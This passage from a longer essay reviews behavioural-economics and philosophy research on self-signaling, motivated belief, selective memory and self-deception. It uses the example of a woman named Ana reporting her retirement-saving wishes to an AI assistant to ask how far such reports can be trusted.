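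The response times support the same conclusion. Strongly biased students were especially fast when they confirmed a guess. Searching a female-looking character for male features should have slowed them down, so the researchers suspect that they were dismissing the evidence rather than reinterpreting it. Faster answers usually come with more confidence, but the link was weaker in this group. A quick answer from Ana might likewise mean that she is sure, or that she would rather not think about the question for long.

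### Private choices with something at stake

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite studies that are closer to telling an assistant what one wants than the experiments with cold water and Korean characters are. In these studies, people adjusted their answers to personality questionnaires, or the amounts they pledged to charity, toward whatever would be a good sign. Impression management could explain some of this if participants cared what a researcher would think of their answers. Economists have tried to remove that motive by making choices anonymous and attaching real consequences to them.

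Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) offered Pakistani men a bonus of about a fifth of a day's wage for ticking a box that thanked the US government, which had funded the study. When the answers were anonymous, between 25% and 33% of the men turned the money down. Fewer refused when the researchers made the answers public, whereas more should have if they had been afraid that someone would find out.

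Bénabou and colleagues (2024) asked German university students to click anonymously on the statement "I support the destruction of the environment". The students understood that the only effect of clicking would be a donation of €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They could instead click on a statement in favor of protecting the environment, but then no one would receive any money. Forty percent refused to click on the first statement.

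People in both experiments gave up something of value, for themselves or for sick children, to avoid a statement that nobody would ever connect with them. It is less clear that they were protecting an uncertain self-image. A man who knows exactly what he thinks of the United States may refuse the money because he dislikes saying things he doesn't mean. Bénabou and Henkel regard much of this dislike as self-signaling too, since telling a lie is evidence of being dishonest. But for an assistant, it matters a great deal which trait a person is protecting. Ana has a reason to exaggerate if she wants to see herself as prudent, but a reason not to if she wants to see herself as honest.

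The German students' behavior is also hard to explain with the discounting rule. By that rule, anyone who clicked for the sake of the donation had an excellent excuse and should have learned nothing bad about their concern for the environment. Those who refused may have taken the words at face value or had a rule against endorsing such statements, whatever the reason.

A field experiment in China tested a more distinctive prediction, that a reward can make a generous act weaker evidence of one's own generosity. Dubé, Luo and Fang (2015), in *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, worked with a mobile phone company that texted cinema ticket offers to more than 40,000 customers. The offers combined different discounts with different donations to charity, and each customer received one at random. A buyer can conclude that she cares about the charity if the ticket is nearly full price, but if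 it is very cheap, she may only have wanted a cheap ticket.

Bigger discounts sold more tickets when there was no donation or a small one. With larger donations, sales rose with the discount up to a point and then fell. Customers also gave lower ratings for "feeling good about themselves" when a large donation came with a large discount.

Customers might have suspected that something was wrong with the tickets. *Why Donors Prefer a Way Out to a Fuzzy Feeling*, an account from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports the researchers' reply that people readily bought heavily discounted tickets when there was no donation. That answers the worry about quality, but customers may still have doubted that a company selling tickets so cheaply would also pay the charity.

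The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the customers' motives. According to Chicago Booth's *Pairing Donations and Discounts Can Backfire*, they estimated that the response to donations came mainly from how buying made people feel about themselves, not from altruism. Nobody observed either motive directly, so this split depends on the model being right. The fall in sales doesn't depend on the model, and it is harder to explain with rival theories.

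Other researchers have found a smaller role for self-image. Exley and Kessler (2023), whose work Bénabou and Henkel review, repeated the experiment in which people can decline free information about how their choice will affect someone else. They added a condition in which the money at stake went to a third person instead of the chooser, so the choice could not reveal whether the chooser was selfish. Fewer people declined the information, but many still did. Exley and Kessler concluded that self-image accounted for between 19% and 34% of the refusals, and that inattention, confusion and other causes accounted for the rest.

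### Changing what a choice reveals

The best feature of the cold-water study is that the researchers varied what an act would indicate without changing its effects. Some recent experiments have done the same with more ordinary choices.

Before a ballot on whether to ban the dehorning of cattle, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2024) told half of their participants that people who harm animals also tend to harm people. They told the other half that empathy with animals and empathy with people are unrelated. The ban would have the same effect on the cattle either way, but a vote for it was a better sign of character in the first group, and that group was more likely to support it. Bénabou and Henkel note that the researchers recorded how people intended to vote and, afterwards, how they said they had voted. So, strictly speaking, the information changed what people said about their votes, which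 is the change that matters to an assistant.

Henkel and Zimpelmann (2025) found something similar with investments. They told participants how much small random samples of stockholders and other people had given to charity. The less generous the stockholders in the sample seemed, the less likely participants were to choose stocks for themselves. Stocks may suit Ana's wishes for her old age, but if she thinks stockholders are greedy, she may tell her assistant that she isn't interested.

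### Reminders and gifts that may not happen

Two predictions of self-signaling theory have done badly in experiments, and both bear on how an assistant might ask questions and store the answers.

If people act partly to convince themselves that they are good, they should behave better when something will later remind them of what they did. Van der Weele and von Siemens (2020) asked participants to make a donation decision and then gave them a bracelet. One group would earn a bonus if they came back two weeks later with the bracelet intact, and the other group only had to come back. If people expected the bracelet to remind them of how generous they had been, the first group should have given more. Bénabou and Henkel report no significant difference between the groups.

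A second experiment by the same researchers suggests one reason. Participants competed at push-ups and learned whether they had done well or badly compared with others. They later changed what they said about how well push-ups measure fitness, how much fitness mattered to them and why they had entered, in ways that made their result look better. Someone who can reinterpret a selfish choice afterwards has less to fear from a reminder of it. More simply, people may remember a donation for two weeks without a bracelet, or they may not think one small gift in a laboratory shows much about them.

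Memory did matter in an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2019), in which forgetting was almost certain. Participants saw the chances of success of 20 projects and could spend money on each one, although this did not affect returns. Two weeks later, they decided how much they would pay to continue the projects. Participants who knew they would be reminded only of their spending spent more than those who would also see the chances of success again, and they spent the most on the best projects. They were using their spending to leave themselves a message, but the message was accurate and mainly about which projects deserved more money, so it is weak evidence that people leave flattering messages about their own character.

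The bracelet study also tests fairly directly whether Ana would flatter herself more if she expected her assistant to quote her later, and it gives no reason to think she would.

The second prediction is that people should be more generous when their gift may never take effect. Grossman (2015) had participants divide money with someone else, knowing that their decision either would count or had a one-in-three chance of counting. When the decision might not count, generosity cost a third as much on average. Participants were slightly more generous then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

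The model allows for such a result. In the example of Ana's two possible reports, a reluctant saver loses 3 by exaggerating when her report fully determines the outcome, and 1 when it has a third of that effect. If she takes her words at face value and the good news is worth less than 1 to her, she tells the truth in both cases. If it is worth more than 3, she exaggerates in both. Only people in between change their answer, and Grossman's sample may have had few of them. People may also give themselves less credit for a gift they will probably never have to make, which would reduce the pleasure along with the loss.

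Researchers have found clearer differences when they removed the consequences altogether. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012) asked people how much they would pay to protect endangered animals, and how much for a restaurant voucher. People named higher amounts for the animals when the question was hypothetical than when they would really have to pay. Their answers for the voucher did not differ significantly, so carelessness about hypothetical questions cannot be the whole explanation. Bénabou and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people were more willing to give up money for a good cause when their choice had no consequences than when there was some chance it would take effect.

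These results seem to count against Prelec and Bodner's suggestion that people can take an act as a sign of who they are only if it has some chance of taking effect. The participants may have wanted to impress the researchers, but they may also have seen themselves as somewhat more generous because of choices that could never cost them anything. In that case, telling Ana that a question about her savings is hypothetical would not make her answer more candid.

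## Motivated belief about past and future wishes

Even a candid answer can be wrong, because Ana can only report what she believes. In self-signaling, her statement comes first and may then change what she believes about herself. With a motivated belief, she already holds a convenient, biased view of what she used to want or will want later by the time the assistant asks, and she reports it honestly. People form such views by avoiding unwelcome information, giving it too little weight when they do get it, and forgetting it afterwards.

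### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) designed the standard experiment on avoidance, which Bénabou and Henkel describe in detail. Each participant chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. The choice also determined whether a stranger got $1 or $5. When participants knew that option A would leave the stranger with only $1, 74% gave up a dollar and chose option B. Another 32 participants did not know which option was better for the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked. Of those who did not, 87% took the $6.

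Anyone who would give up $1 so that a stranger can have $4 more should click. Bénabou and Henkel think most of the people who didn't click already suspected they would make the selfish choice, and preferred not to make it knowingly. Refusing to look also reflects badly on a person, but in a model by Grossman and van der Weele (2017), it damages self-image less than knowingly taking the money does, so moderately selfish people are better off not looking.

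The original sample was very small, but the result has held up. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. It is much less certain that they did so to protect their self-image. If Exley and Kessler's estimate of 19% to 34% held for avoiders across all 22 studies, only about 8% to 14% of all participants would have avoided the information for that reason. Some of the other avoiders were probably confused, since Koppel and colleagues (2025) found that 22% of participants misunderstood important features of even a simple game of dividing money.

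For many people, the wish not to know is also weak. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) gave participants an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants could then take about $2.50 for themselves or donate whatever was in the envelope. Slightly under half left the envelope closed when opening it was free, compared with about 30% when leaving it closed cost them ten cents and about 70% when opening it cost ten cents. In Grossman's (2014) experiment, participants almost never avoided information when they had to actively choose not to learn it.

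Suppose Ana's assistant still has the conversation from ten years ago in which she said she wanted to save 10%. If she never opens it, she can honestly say that, as far as she remembers, she has always been relaxed about saving. Or she may look, but stop too soon. Heese and Chen (2025) let people gather information about whether a profitable decision would harm someone else, and found that they stopped searching earlier when the news so far was good. Ana could similarly read her old messages only until she found one in which she sounded carefree about money, and then quote that real message to the assistant.

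### Giving bad news too little weight

Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond to unwelcome news that reaches them whether or not they look for it. Participants took an IQ test and estimated how they had done compared with others. In the experiment by Möbius and colleagues, participants first stated the probability that they were in the top half. They then received four signals, each indicating the top or bottom half with a 75% chance of being correct. After each signal, they stated the probability again, with a reward for accuracy.

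By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after one favorable signal, or to 25% after one unfavorable signal. After two of each, she should be back at 50%. But suppose she counts the two unfavorable signals as one. The favorable signals multiply her odds by 9 and the unfavorable ones divide them by only 3, so she ends up with odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, which is much too confident even though she gave every signal some weight.

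In both experiments, participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but too little to bad news. The difference disappeared when the signals were about a robot's performance or a meaningless card task, so participants did not simply find bad news harder to process. Eil and Rao found the same pattern when participants learned how attractive others had rated them after speed dating. Those who thought they ranked near the bottom on IQ had to be paid to learn their true rank, whereas those who thought they ranked near the top would pay to find out.

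Other researchers have not found this tilt toward good news. In an experiment by Coutts (2019), participants did not respond more to good news than to bad, but they knew they would learn the truth at the end. Drobner (2022) suggested that people gain little from a flattering belief if they will soon have to give it up. To test this, Drobner varied whether participants expected to learn their IQ rank, and found more bias among those who did not expect to. Barron (2021) found no bias when the signals concerned the contents of an urn that determined participants' earnings. Bénabou and Henkel take Barron's result as a sign that people distort evidence to protect their view of themselves rather than to enjoy the prospect of money.

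Ana will not find out for decades what she wants at seventy, so if Drobner is right, she could enjoy a mistaken belief about it for a long time. An older colleague regrets saving so little, while Ana's retired aunt has more money than she can use. If Ana gives her aunt's story full weight and her colleague's only half, she may sincerely tell the assistant that her older selves will be happy with 6%. Barron's result suggests that she would do this only if her self-image were involved, for example because she dislikes seeing herself as someone who neglects her future. The extra money 6% leaves her to spend might not be enough.

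It is unclear how far precise evidence would help her. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer found that exact feedback prevented self-deception about speed. But Wang and colleagues (2023), in a study that Bénabou and Henkel review, showed Muslim students in China a graph of how much fasting lowers exam results, in a year when the national exam fell during Ramadan. The students were paid to read the size of the effect off the graph accurately, yet they understated it by a large amount. Such understatements were half as common among students who had first read clerics' arguments that they could postpone the fast. The number was equally easy to read in both groups, but it was less threatening to students who had permission to eat.

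An assistant also could not measure Ana's bias in one area and assume that it applies in others. Buser and colleagues (2018) gave participants three different IQ tests and found no significant correlation across the tests in how unevenly they updated their beliefs.

### Forgetting bad news

Zimmermann (2020) found that the effect of bad news also depends on how much time has passed. Participants took an IQ test and received an imperfect signal about their rank. Those who stated their new beliefs immediately gave good and bad news its proper weight. Among those who stated them a month later, participants with good news were still much more confident than before the signal, but participants with bad news had lowered their estimates very little. Those with bad news were also less likely to remember the signal, or even that they had taken an IQ test.

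Ordinary forgetting would affect good and bad news alike. Zimmermann also found that larger rewards for accuracy led people to make better use of bad news but not of good news, which suggests that they still remembered some of the bad news. People may therefore accept an unwelcome fact the day they learn it but later stop using it.

People can also remember things that never happened. Chew and colleagues (2020) tested people on a few puzzles, then months later showed them the same puzzles along with two new ones. Participants forgot their failures more often than their successes, remembered some failures as successes, and claimed to have solved puzzles they had never seen.

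A good way to check whether a belief is motivated is to see if the bias disappears when the same kind of fact no longer reflects on the person. Carlson and colleagues (2020) found that people remembered having given more money to others than they really had. When a computer had made the choices at random, so the amounts no longer reflected on anyone's generosity, people's memories were not biased, even though the amounts were just as hard to remember.

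If Ana decides at thirty that she wants to save 10% and then fails, remembering the wish means remembering a failure. This gives her a reason to forget the wish that she would not have if she had succeeded. What she tells the assistant would then be least accurate about the past wishes she did not live up to.

### How many children people remember wanting

The evidence closest to Ana's case concerns wishes rather than IQ scores, and comes from a long-running survey in Kenya. *Selective Memory around Big Life Decisions* (Müller, 2022) reports on 3,936 women and men who had said, at about age 22, how many children they wanted in total. Ten or eleven years later, interviewers asked them how many they now wanted and how many they had originally said they wanted.

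Most had changed their minds: 54% now wanted more children than before and 18% wanted fewer. Only 34% correctly remembered their earlier answer, while 43% named too high a number and 23% too low a number. On average, their memories fitted the formula

remembered wish = 0.58 × current wish + 0.40 × past wish

so the current wish counted for more than the wish they were trying to remember. If Ana's memory followed the same formula, she would recall having wanted to save about 7.5% instead of 10%. (Nobody has estimated these weights for saving.)

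By the second interview, 29% of respondents already had more children than they had once wanted. They were 13 percentage points less likely than the others to remember their earlier wish correctly. Bénabou and Henkel, who give a smaller sample of 1,428, report that such parents were over 25 percentage points more likely to overstate how many they had wanted. Because of these errors, comparing the number of children people had with the number they remembered wanting let Müller identify only half of those who really had more than they had wanted.

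The overstatement was greater for people with more unplanned children and when those children were older. In the year a first child beyond the desired number was born, parents overstated their earlier wish by 0.75 children on average. After about three years, the average parent remembered having wanted that child all along. For a second such child, it took about nine years. These figures come from comparing different parents rather than following the same ones, but they suggest that people revise their memory of what they wanted gradually, one child at a time.

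Several explanations do not require a motive. A respondent who accidentally gave too low a number at 22 would later seem both to have more children than they had wanted and to overstate their earlier wish. Such random errors should cancel out in the average for everyone with the same number of children, but people with two children overstated their earlier wish by 0.28 on average, and people with five by 0.74. These averages also count against the idea that people had forgotten their earlier wish and guessed sensibly from the size of their family, because sensible guesses would be right on average.

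It is harder to rule out that people may simply start from what they want today and adjust too little when they recall an earlier wish, much as projection bias leads them to do when they look ahead. Müller points out that respondents who were still three or four children short of their earlier wish, and had since lowered it, remembered that wish as smaller than it was. Extra children cannot have distorted their memories, but people who start from their current wish would make the same mistake with or without a motive.

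Respondents remembered their earlier wishes better when they were paid for a correct answer, except for parents who had more children than they had wanted. Payment helped both these parents and the other respondents name a former vice president, although the difference between the two questions was only marginally significant. The parents also spent as much extra time thinking as everyone else when they were offered money, so Müller concludes that they had probably forgotten their earlier wish rather than concealed it. If so, we can learn little from the effect of payment about why they forgot.

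Müller's best evidence of a motive came from an offer to show respondents their original answer. To see it privately on a tablet, they only had to remind the interviewer at the end of the survey. A randomly chosen 40% would also receive 20 shillings for doing so, about a third of the median respondent's hourly earnings.

| Time between offer and end of survey | Children at second interview | Accepted without payment | Accepted with payment |
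|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | No more than once wanted | 40% | 60% |
| About 30 minutes | More than once wanted | 40% | 48% |
| Just under 20 minutes | No more than once wanted | 50% | 72% |
| Just under 20 minutes | More than once wanted | 48% | 68% |

In the longer interviews, parents with more children than they had wanted were far less likely than other parents to accept the payment, as if some of them would rather lose the money than see the answer. The team found no such difference in later, shorter interviews. Müller suggests that people need time to forget an offer they would prefer to ignore. Among those offered money, acceptance did fall faster with delay for these parents than for others. But Müller did not assign the delays at random, and without this explanation the later interviews would count as a failed replication.

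A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Some people had missed the earlier interview, so they were offered 20 shillings without the information. Among respondents with four or more children, adding the information to the offer lowered acceptance by 11 points. It did not have this effect on people with smaller families, who seldom had more children than they had wanted.

Together, the results make it likely that some parents prefer not to know what they once wanted. But most of the bias toward current wishes could be ordinary error, since it appears throughout the sample, not only among people with something to regret.

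### Expecting wishes to stay the same

*The Illusion of Stable Fertility Preferences* (Müller, Hamory and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same survey, supports the view that errors of memory don't benefit the people who make them. It followed 351 young women whose average age was 19 at the first interview. Over nine years, 63% of them changed the number of children they wanted, and 20% changed it by two or more. When asked at the second interview how many they had wanted about three years before, most gave exactly the number they currently wanted.

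A desire to justify unplanned children cannot be the main reason, because by the second interview, 100 of the 277 women who took part again had lowered the number of children they wanted and only 76 had raised it. It seems more likely that people who can't remember an earlier wish assume it was the same as today's.

The women made a similar assumption about the future. At the first interview, Müller and colleagues described 19 situations, such as an improvement in the family's finances or having only daughters, and asked them whether they would then want more children, fewer or the same number. Few expected to want more in any of these situations, though many could imagine wanting fewer. Only about a quarter of the women had a child then, so most had no existing family size to justify. Their failure to foresee wanting more looks like projection bias, perhaps combined with a belief that the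 number they had named was already a maximum.

If Ana says that she has always wanted to save about 6% and always will, we can't tell from her words alone whether she has a motive for saying so or is simply assuming that her past and future wishes match her present one.

### From memory to forecast

People also use what they remember to predict what they will do and want, so a biased memory can distort what they say about the future. Huffman and colleagues (2022) asked about 230 store managers to recall their rank in an earlier performance contest and predict their rank in a future one. Their employer had already told them their earlier rank, and the researchers rewarded accuracy. About 56% remembered a better rank than the true one, and 24% remembered a worse one. Managers near the bottom have little room to remember a worse rank, but across the whole group, random mistakes would not make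 flattering errors more than twice as common as unflattering ones. The managers who remembered better ranks predicted better ones.

Gym attendance is closer to Ana's problem, because people often want to go more than they do. *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* (Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, 2023) found that gym members overestimated both how often they had gone and how often they would go. According to Bénabou and Henkel, over 70% overestimated their past visits. Members with more inflated memories also made more inflated forecasts and expected to come closer to their goals. They were willing to pay less for incentives to go more often, which Bénabou and Henkel describe as lower demand for commitment devices, arrangements people make now to avoid giving in to temptation later.

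The members remembered visits better than absences. This may be because remembering visits flatters them, or because a visit is an event and staying at home usually isn't. Sial and colleagues call their evidence of a motive only suggestive. Either cause would affect a forecast in much the same way. In the 2024 version of the paper, Sial and colleagues use a model to show that uneven recall can keep people too optimistic about their self-control in the long run, despite new evidence every week.

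Ana could make the same mistake with money. She remembers the months when she saved and forgets the months when she didn't. She then tells the assistant that she will save more when she is older and doesn't need an automatic transfer. Her forecast would be biased, and she would be sincerely refusing an arrangement that might have protected her later selves from the mistake.

People sometimes seem to become more optimistic when they need motivation. Bönisch and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked students how much studying would improve their exam results. The students' average estimate rose by about 20% as exams approached and fell sharply afterwards. The study tested Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people with weak willpower exaggerate the value of effort when they need to motivate themselves. Students might also have learned from the exam that studying helped less than they had thought, but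 Bénabou and Henkel consider this unlikely because the researchers accounted for ability, earlier effort and outside information.

If saving works like studying, Ana will believe most strongly in its value just before she has to give something up for it, such as in the week before she starts a strict budget. If asked that week what she will want at sixty, she might say 15%. A month after abandoning the budget, she might say 8%, even though she has learned nothing new about her old age and wasn't trying to mislead anyone either time.

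## Whether self-deception is a strategy

Ana's answers before and after her budget were both sincere, but each suited her at the time. Such convenient beliefs raise the suspicion that people somehow arrange to hold them. If they do, motivated beliefs may belong in the same category as strategic misreports, and a rule that discourages lying might discourage them too.

### Two paradoxes

Philosophers have traditionally modeled self-deception on one person deceiving another. When Ana lies to her husband about money, she knows the truth and intentionally gets him to believe something else. If she deceives herself in the same way, two problems arise.

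The static paradox concerns Ana's state of mind. As the deceiver, she believes that she will regret saving only 6%, but as the deceived, she believes that she won't. It is hard to see how anyone could knowingly believe both a claim and its opposite. The dynamic paradox concerns the process. Ana would have to carry out a plan to mislead herself without noticing, because such a plan seldom works on someone who knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that a minority of philosophers doubt for these reasons that self-deception is possible.

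The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim thought it was possible and tried to show it in the laboratory. Mele sets out their four conditions for self-deception:

1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. They hold both at the same time.
3. They are unaware of holding one of them.
4. A motive determines which belief stays out of awareness.

The third condition is meant to remove the static paradox, since only one of the beliefs is conscious. As evidence, Gur and Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some participants wrongly said a voice was not their own, while their skin responses resembled those of people who recognize themselves. Mele replies that the body's reaction to a sound may be too weak to count as a belief. Other psychologists found similar results with the voices of acquaintances, so the participants may have sensed only that the voice was familiar.

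### Bias without a plan

Mele argues that both paradoxes come from comparing self-deception with lying. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to believe something false, which people often do by accident. In Mele's account, a person deceives themselves if a motive biases how they treat the evidence, this bias leads them in the normal way to a false belief, and the evidence they have favors the opposite. Mele offers these conditions as sufficient for self-deception, not as a full definition.

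Suppose Ana reads a sound pension forecast which implies that contributing 6% is too little. She spends an hour looking for faults in it, although she would have accepted a cheerful forecast without checking. If she rejects the forecast, she has deceived herself, though she never believed it and never set out to fool anyone.

Mele describes an experiment by Ziva Kunda that fits this account. Seventy-five women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the alleged danger was modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have read the article more critically or less carefully, but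 they could have done either without first believing its claim.

People can also deceive themselves through deliberate acts that have some other purpose. Mele imagines Beth, a 12-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of herself playing with him and avoids thinking about the times he left her to play ball with her brothers. She does this for comfort, but she may come to believe, wrongly, that he loved her more than he loved anyone else.

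Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose. In his example, a forgetful prankster named Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, counting on believing it when he reads it weeks later. Ike avoids the dynamic paradox because he has forgotten the plan by the time it works. But such cases are unlike ordinary self-deception, which often happens quickly and without preparation.

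### What bias leaves out

William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez object that equally strong wishes lead someone to deceive themselves on some occasions and not on others, and they argue that an intention best explains the difference. Mele answers that people also respond to how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Ana may need little evidence to believe that 6% is enough, because if she is wrong, she won't feel the effects for decades. If she advised pension clients who would stop trusting her if she got her own pension wrong, she might look harder at the same evidence. Bermúdez replies that people sometimes stay unbiased even when the consequences of a mistake favor bias. That is true, but intentions raise the same problem, since someone would still have to explain why Ana formed one on Tuesday and not on Monday.

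Evidence that people manufacture is a harder case for Mele. The students who kept an arm in cold water for longer when this indicated a healthy heart were producing a test result rather than misreading one. Mele argues that their wish for a healthy heart, together with their belief that endurance was a sign of it, could lead them to do this without believing at any level that they were trying to. This removes the need for a hidden intention, but it also means that self-deception includes both slanted readings of evidence and the acts and statements that create it, which the self-signaling model describes.

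Self-deception can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, avoids her teacher and feels dread when an email about her performance arrives. Some philosophers conclude that she knows she is doing badly. Mele thinks suspecting it would be enough to explain her dread. Others who share his approach say that if she does know, she is avoiding the truth rather than deceived about it.

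That may be a sensible way to use the word, but it doesn't explain why Ellen keeps saying something that fails to convince her. The self-signaling model does explain it, because admitting failure would completely convince her that she had failed. Mele would consider the model's division between actor and interpreter unnecessary in ordinary cases, but the model doesn't require a conscious plan.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

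*Distal versus proximal mechanisms of “real” self-deception* (1997), a commentary on Mele, points out that motivational bias explains how people deceive themselves but not why. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers propose that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to keep track of two versions of events and may give the lie away by hesitating or sweating. Someone who believes the false version has neither problem. If such people persuaded others more often and therefore had more descendants, a tendency toward convenient beliefs could have spread without anyone intending it.

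Mele notes that this theory works at least as well without Gur and Sackeim's two contradictory beliefs, because a person who unconsciously knew the truth might still give it away by sweating.

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better leaves out the moral cost of deception. They ask why, if smooth lying is so valuable, people aren't all psychopaths. They suggest that people deceive themselves to keep seeing themselves as moral, and that any success in deceiving others is a side benefit.

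McKay and colleagues also object that people, like Ellen, may not believe their own performance. Von Hippel and Trivers treat self-deceivers as smoother performers, but this holds only if they believe what they are presenting. Some people with severe self-doubt appear confident to everyone else, and others convince only themselves. So Ana's success in persuading her assistant would be poor evidence that she had persuaded herself.

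In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a strong desire to look good, combined with a limited ability to lie, can explain many apparent biases, and that conscious beliefs are not optimized mainly for accuracy. A perfect liar could keep accurate beliefs and say whatever was useful, but everyone else is more convincing when they believe what they say, so a reward for saying something also rewards believing it. If this is right, people should deceive themselves most about things where they want to impress others and find it hard to lie.

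### When people expect to persuade someone

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether the prospect of persuading others changes what people privately believe. In Munich, 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they would meet other participants, who played employers, and could earn €15 by convincing these employers that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any meetings, everyone stated the probability that they were in the top two. The researchers made clear that no other participant would see this figure, and accurate statements gave the best chance of winning €3.

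Two people in every four are in the top two, so accurate beliefs would average 50%. Participants who did not know about the meetings averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one very pessimistic person in the first group. A second experiment with 400 people gave stronger evidence, with averages of 54.4% and 60.8%.

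The researchers then tested whether confidence helped. Each contestant saw a colored ball that had a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether they were in the top two, so chance made some contestants more confident than others with the same score. At the meetings, contestants said only one sentence, which stated how likely they were to be in the top two. For each percentage point of extra private confidence, employers rated that likelihood about 0.3 points higher. About half of the effect came from the number contestants stated, and the rest presumably came from how they looked and sounded.

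The second experiment is also relevant to the moral objection. Expecting to persuade had a stronger effect on people who thought confidence is persuasive, and Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign that people were trying to reduce their guilt about lying. These results favor Von Hippel and Trivers's account in this setting, though exaggerating a test score to a stranger may not cause much guilt.

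Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, found a similar effect with written persuasion. They gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test. Half wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their scores, with a reward for accuracy. The other half made the estimate first. Relative to true scores, the estimates of those who wrote first were higher than the other group's by 0.8 of a question out of about 30. In a laboratory version with 100 students, the gap was 2.8 questions.

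In this design, the essay came before the estimate, so people may have persuaded themselves by writing it. Schwardmann and van der Weele measured beliefs before any attempt at persuasion, so their result is better evidence that expecting to persuade someone is enough. But Soldà and colleagues also let some participants choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly, before they wrote or estimated anything. In the laboratory, the share of correct answers among the chosen questions was 12 percentage points too high to be representative for people about to write an essay, and 5 points too low for people about to estimate their scores. Online, the future essay writers chose a fairly representative set, while the others concentrated on questions they had found difficult. The prospect of persuading someone may therefore make people less self-critical without making them seek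 out favorable feedback.

Soldà and colleagues estimate that the added confidence made the essays more persuasive. The direct comparison is less clear, because reviewers did not overrate the essay-first group significantly more than the other in either study.

All these experiments concern test scores, which had a correct value that participants could not know exactly. If people can shift their beliefs about a test they took minutes ago, it should be at least as easy for Ana to shift her beliefs about what she will want at seventy. However, none of these experiments measured wishes.

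### Choosing what to see first

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (2023) comes closest to testing the dynamic paradox. Its experiments, with more than 9,000 participants, examined whether people seek out conditions that make it easier to bias their own judgment, and whether doing so reduces the bias.

Each participant advised a client to choose one of two products. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. Participants saw the result of one random draw from B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried a commission. By Bayes' rule, a draw of $2 raises B's chance of paying to 67%, so B is better for the client. A draw of $0 lowers it to 50%, so A is better.

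All advisers saw both the draw and the commission before making a recommendation, but could choose which to see first. Among online participants, 55% chose to see the commission first, as did 45% of a sample who said they worked in finance or law. When seeing the commission first cost five cents, 41% of online participants still chose to. Others wanted to protect themselves from temptation, and 30% paid five cents to see the draw first.

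When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, advisers who had asked to see the commission first, and did, were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than advisers who had asked to see the draw first, and did. The order itself mattered, because there was no such gap among advisers whom the researchers gave the order they had not chosen. If the gap had arisen only because selfish people prefer to see the commission first, it would have appeared among these advisers too.

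Saccardo and Serra-Garcia conclude that people who actively seek room for bias can still use it. That weakens the dynamic paradox, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to believe something false. Some advisers may have just been curious about the commission, and others may have judged the products correctly and taken it anyway. Advisers did give unwelcome draws too little weight in their stated beliefs, but there was only weak evidence that those who had sought out the commission did this more than others.

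Before looking at her pension forecast, Ana could do something similar by asking her assistant what she could afford if she saved only 6%. Her choice to ask first could lead her to a belief she didn't choose.

### Three meanings of "strategic"

Part of the dispute is about what "strategic" means. A distortion can be consciously intended, as when Ana names a low figure to pull down an average. It can also respond to incentives, growing when it brings a larger benefit, whether or not the person notices. For example, a child may cry longer when crying brings a parent, without having planned it. Or the tendency to distort can have evolved because it helped people's ancestors.

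| Distortion | Consciously intended | Responsive to incentives | Selected for its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreport | Yes, to change what the assistant does | Yes | Possibly |
| Impression management | Often, but to look good | Yes | Possibly |
| Self-signaling | Usually not | Yes, in some experiments | Unknown |
| Motivated belief | Usually not | Yes, in some experiments | Possibly |
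| Unmotivated error | No | No | Not for misleading others |

Self-signaling and motivated belief are therefore non-strategic for the purpose of classifying Ana's report, because she does not intend them to influence the assistant. They can still respond to incentives. The students who classified Korean characters confirmed more of their guesses when the bonus was for guessing, and the Munich contestants became more confident when confidence might earn them €15. The evidence for evolutionary selection is much weaker. These experiments show that overconfidence can be useful today, as the theory requires, but a habit people learn during their lives could produce the same results.

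Whether a deception is intentional makes a practical difference to the listener. *Errors, Lies, and Self-Deception*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a liar can be reliable ten times in a row and save the lie for when it is most useful. People who deceive themselves cannot time the deception so carefully, but if their beliefs respond to incentives, those beliefs may also be least accurate when a lot depends on them.

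Suppose Ana's assistant gives a wish more weight when she sounds certain of it. She could pretend to be certain, but pretending is hard with an assistant that has learned her voice and habits. The persuasion experiments suggest that she might instead become certain without planning to. A small reward for accuracy might not prevent this, since it didn't for the Munich contestants.

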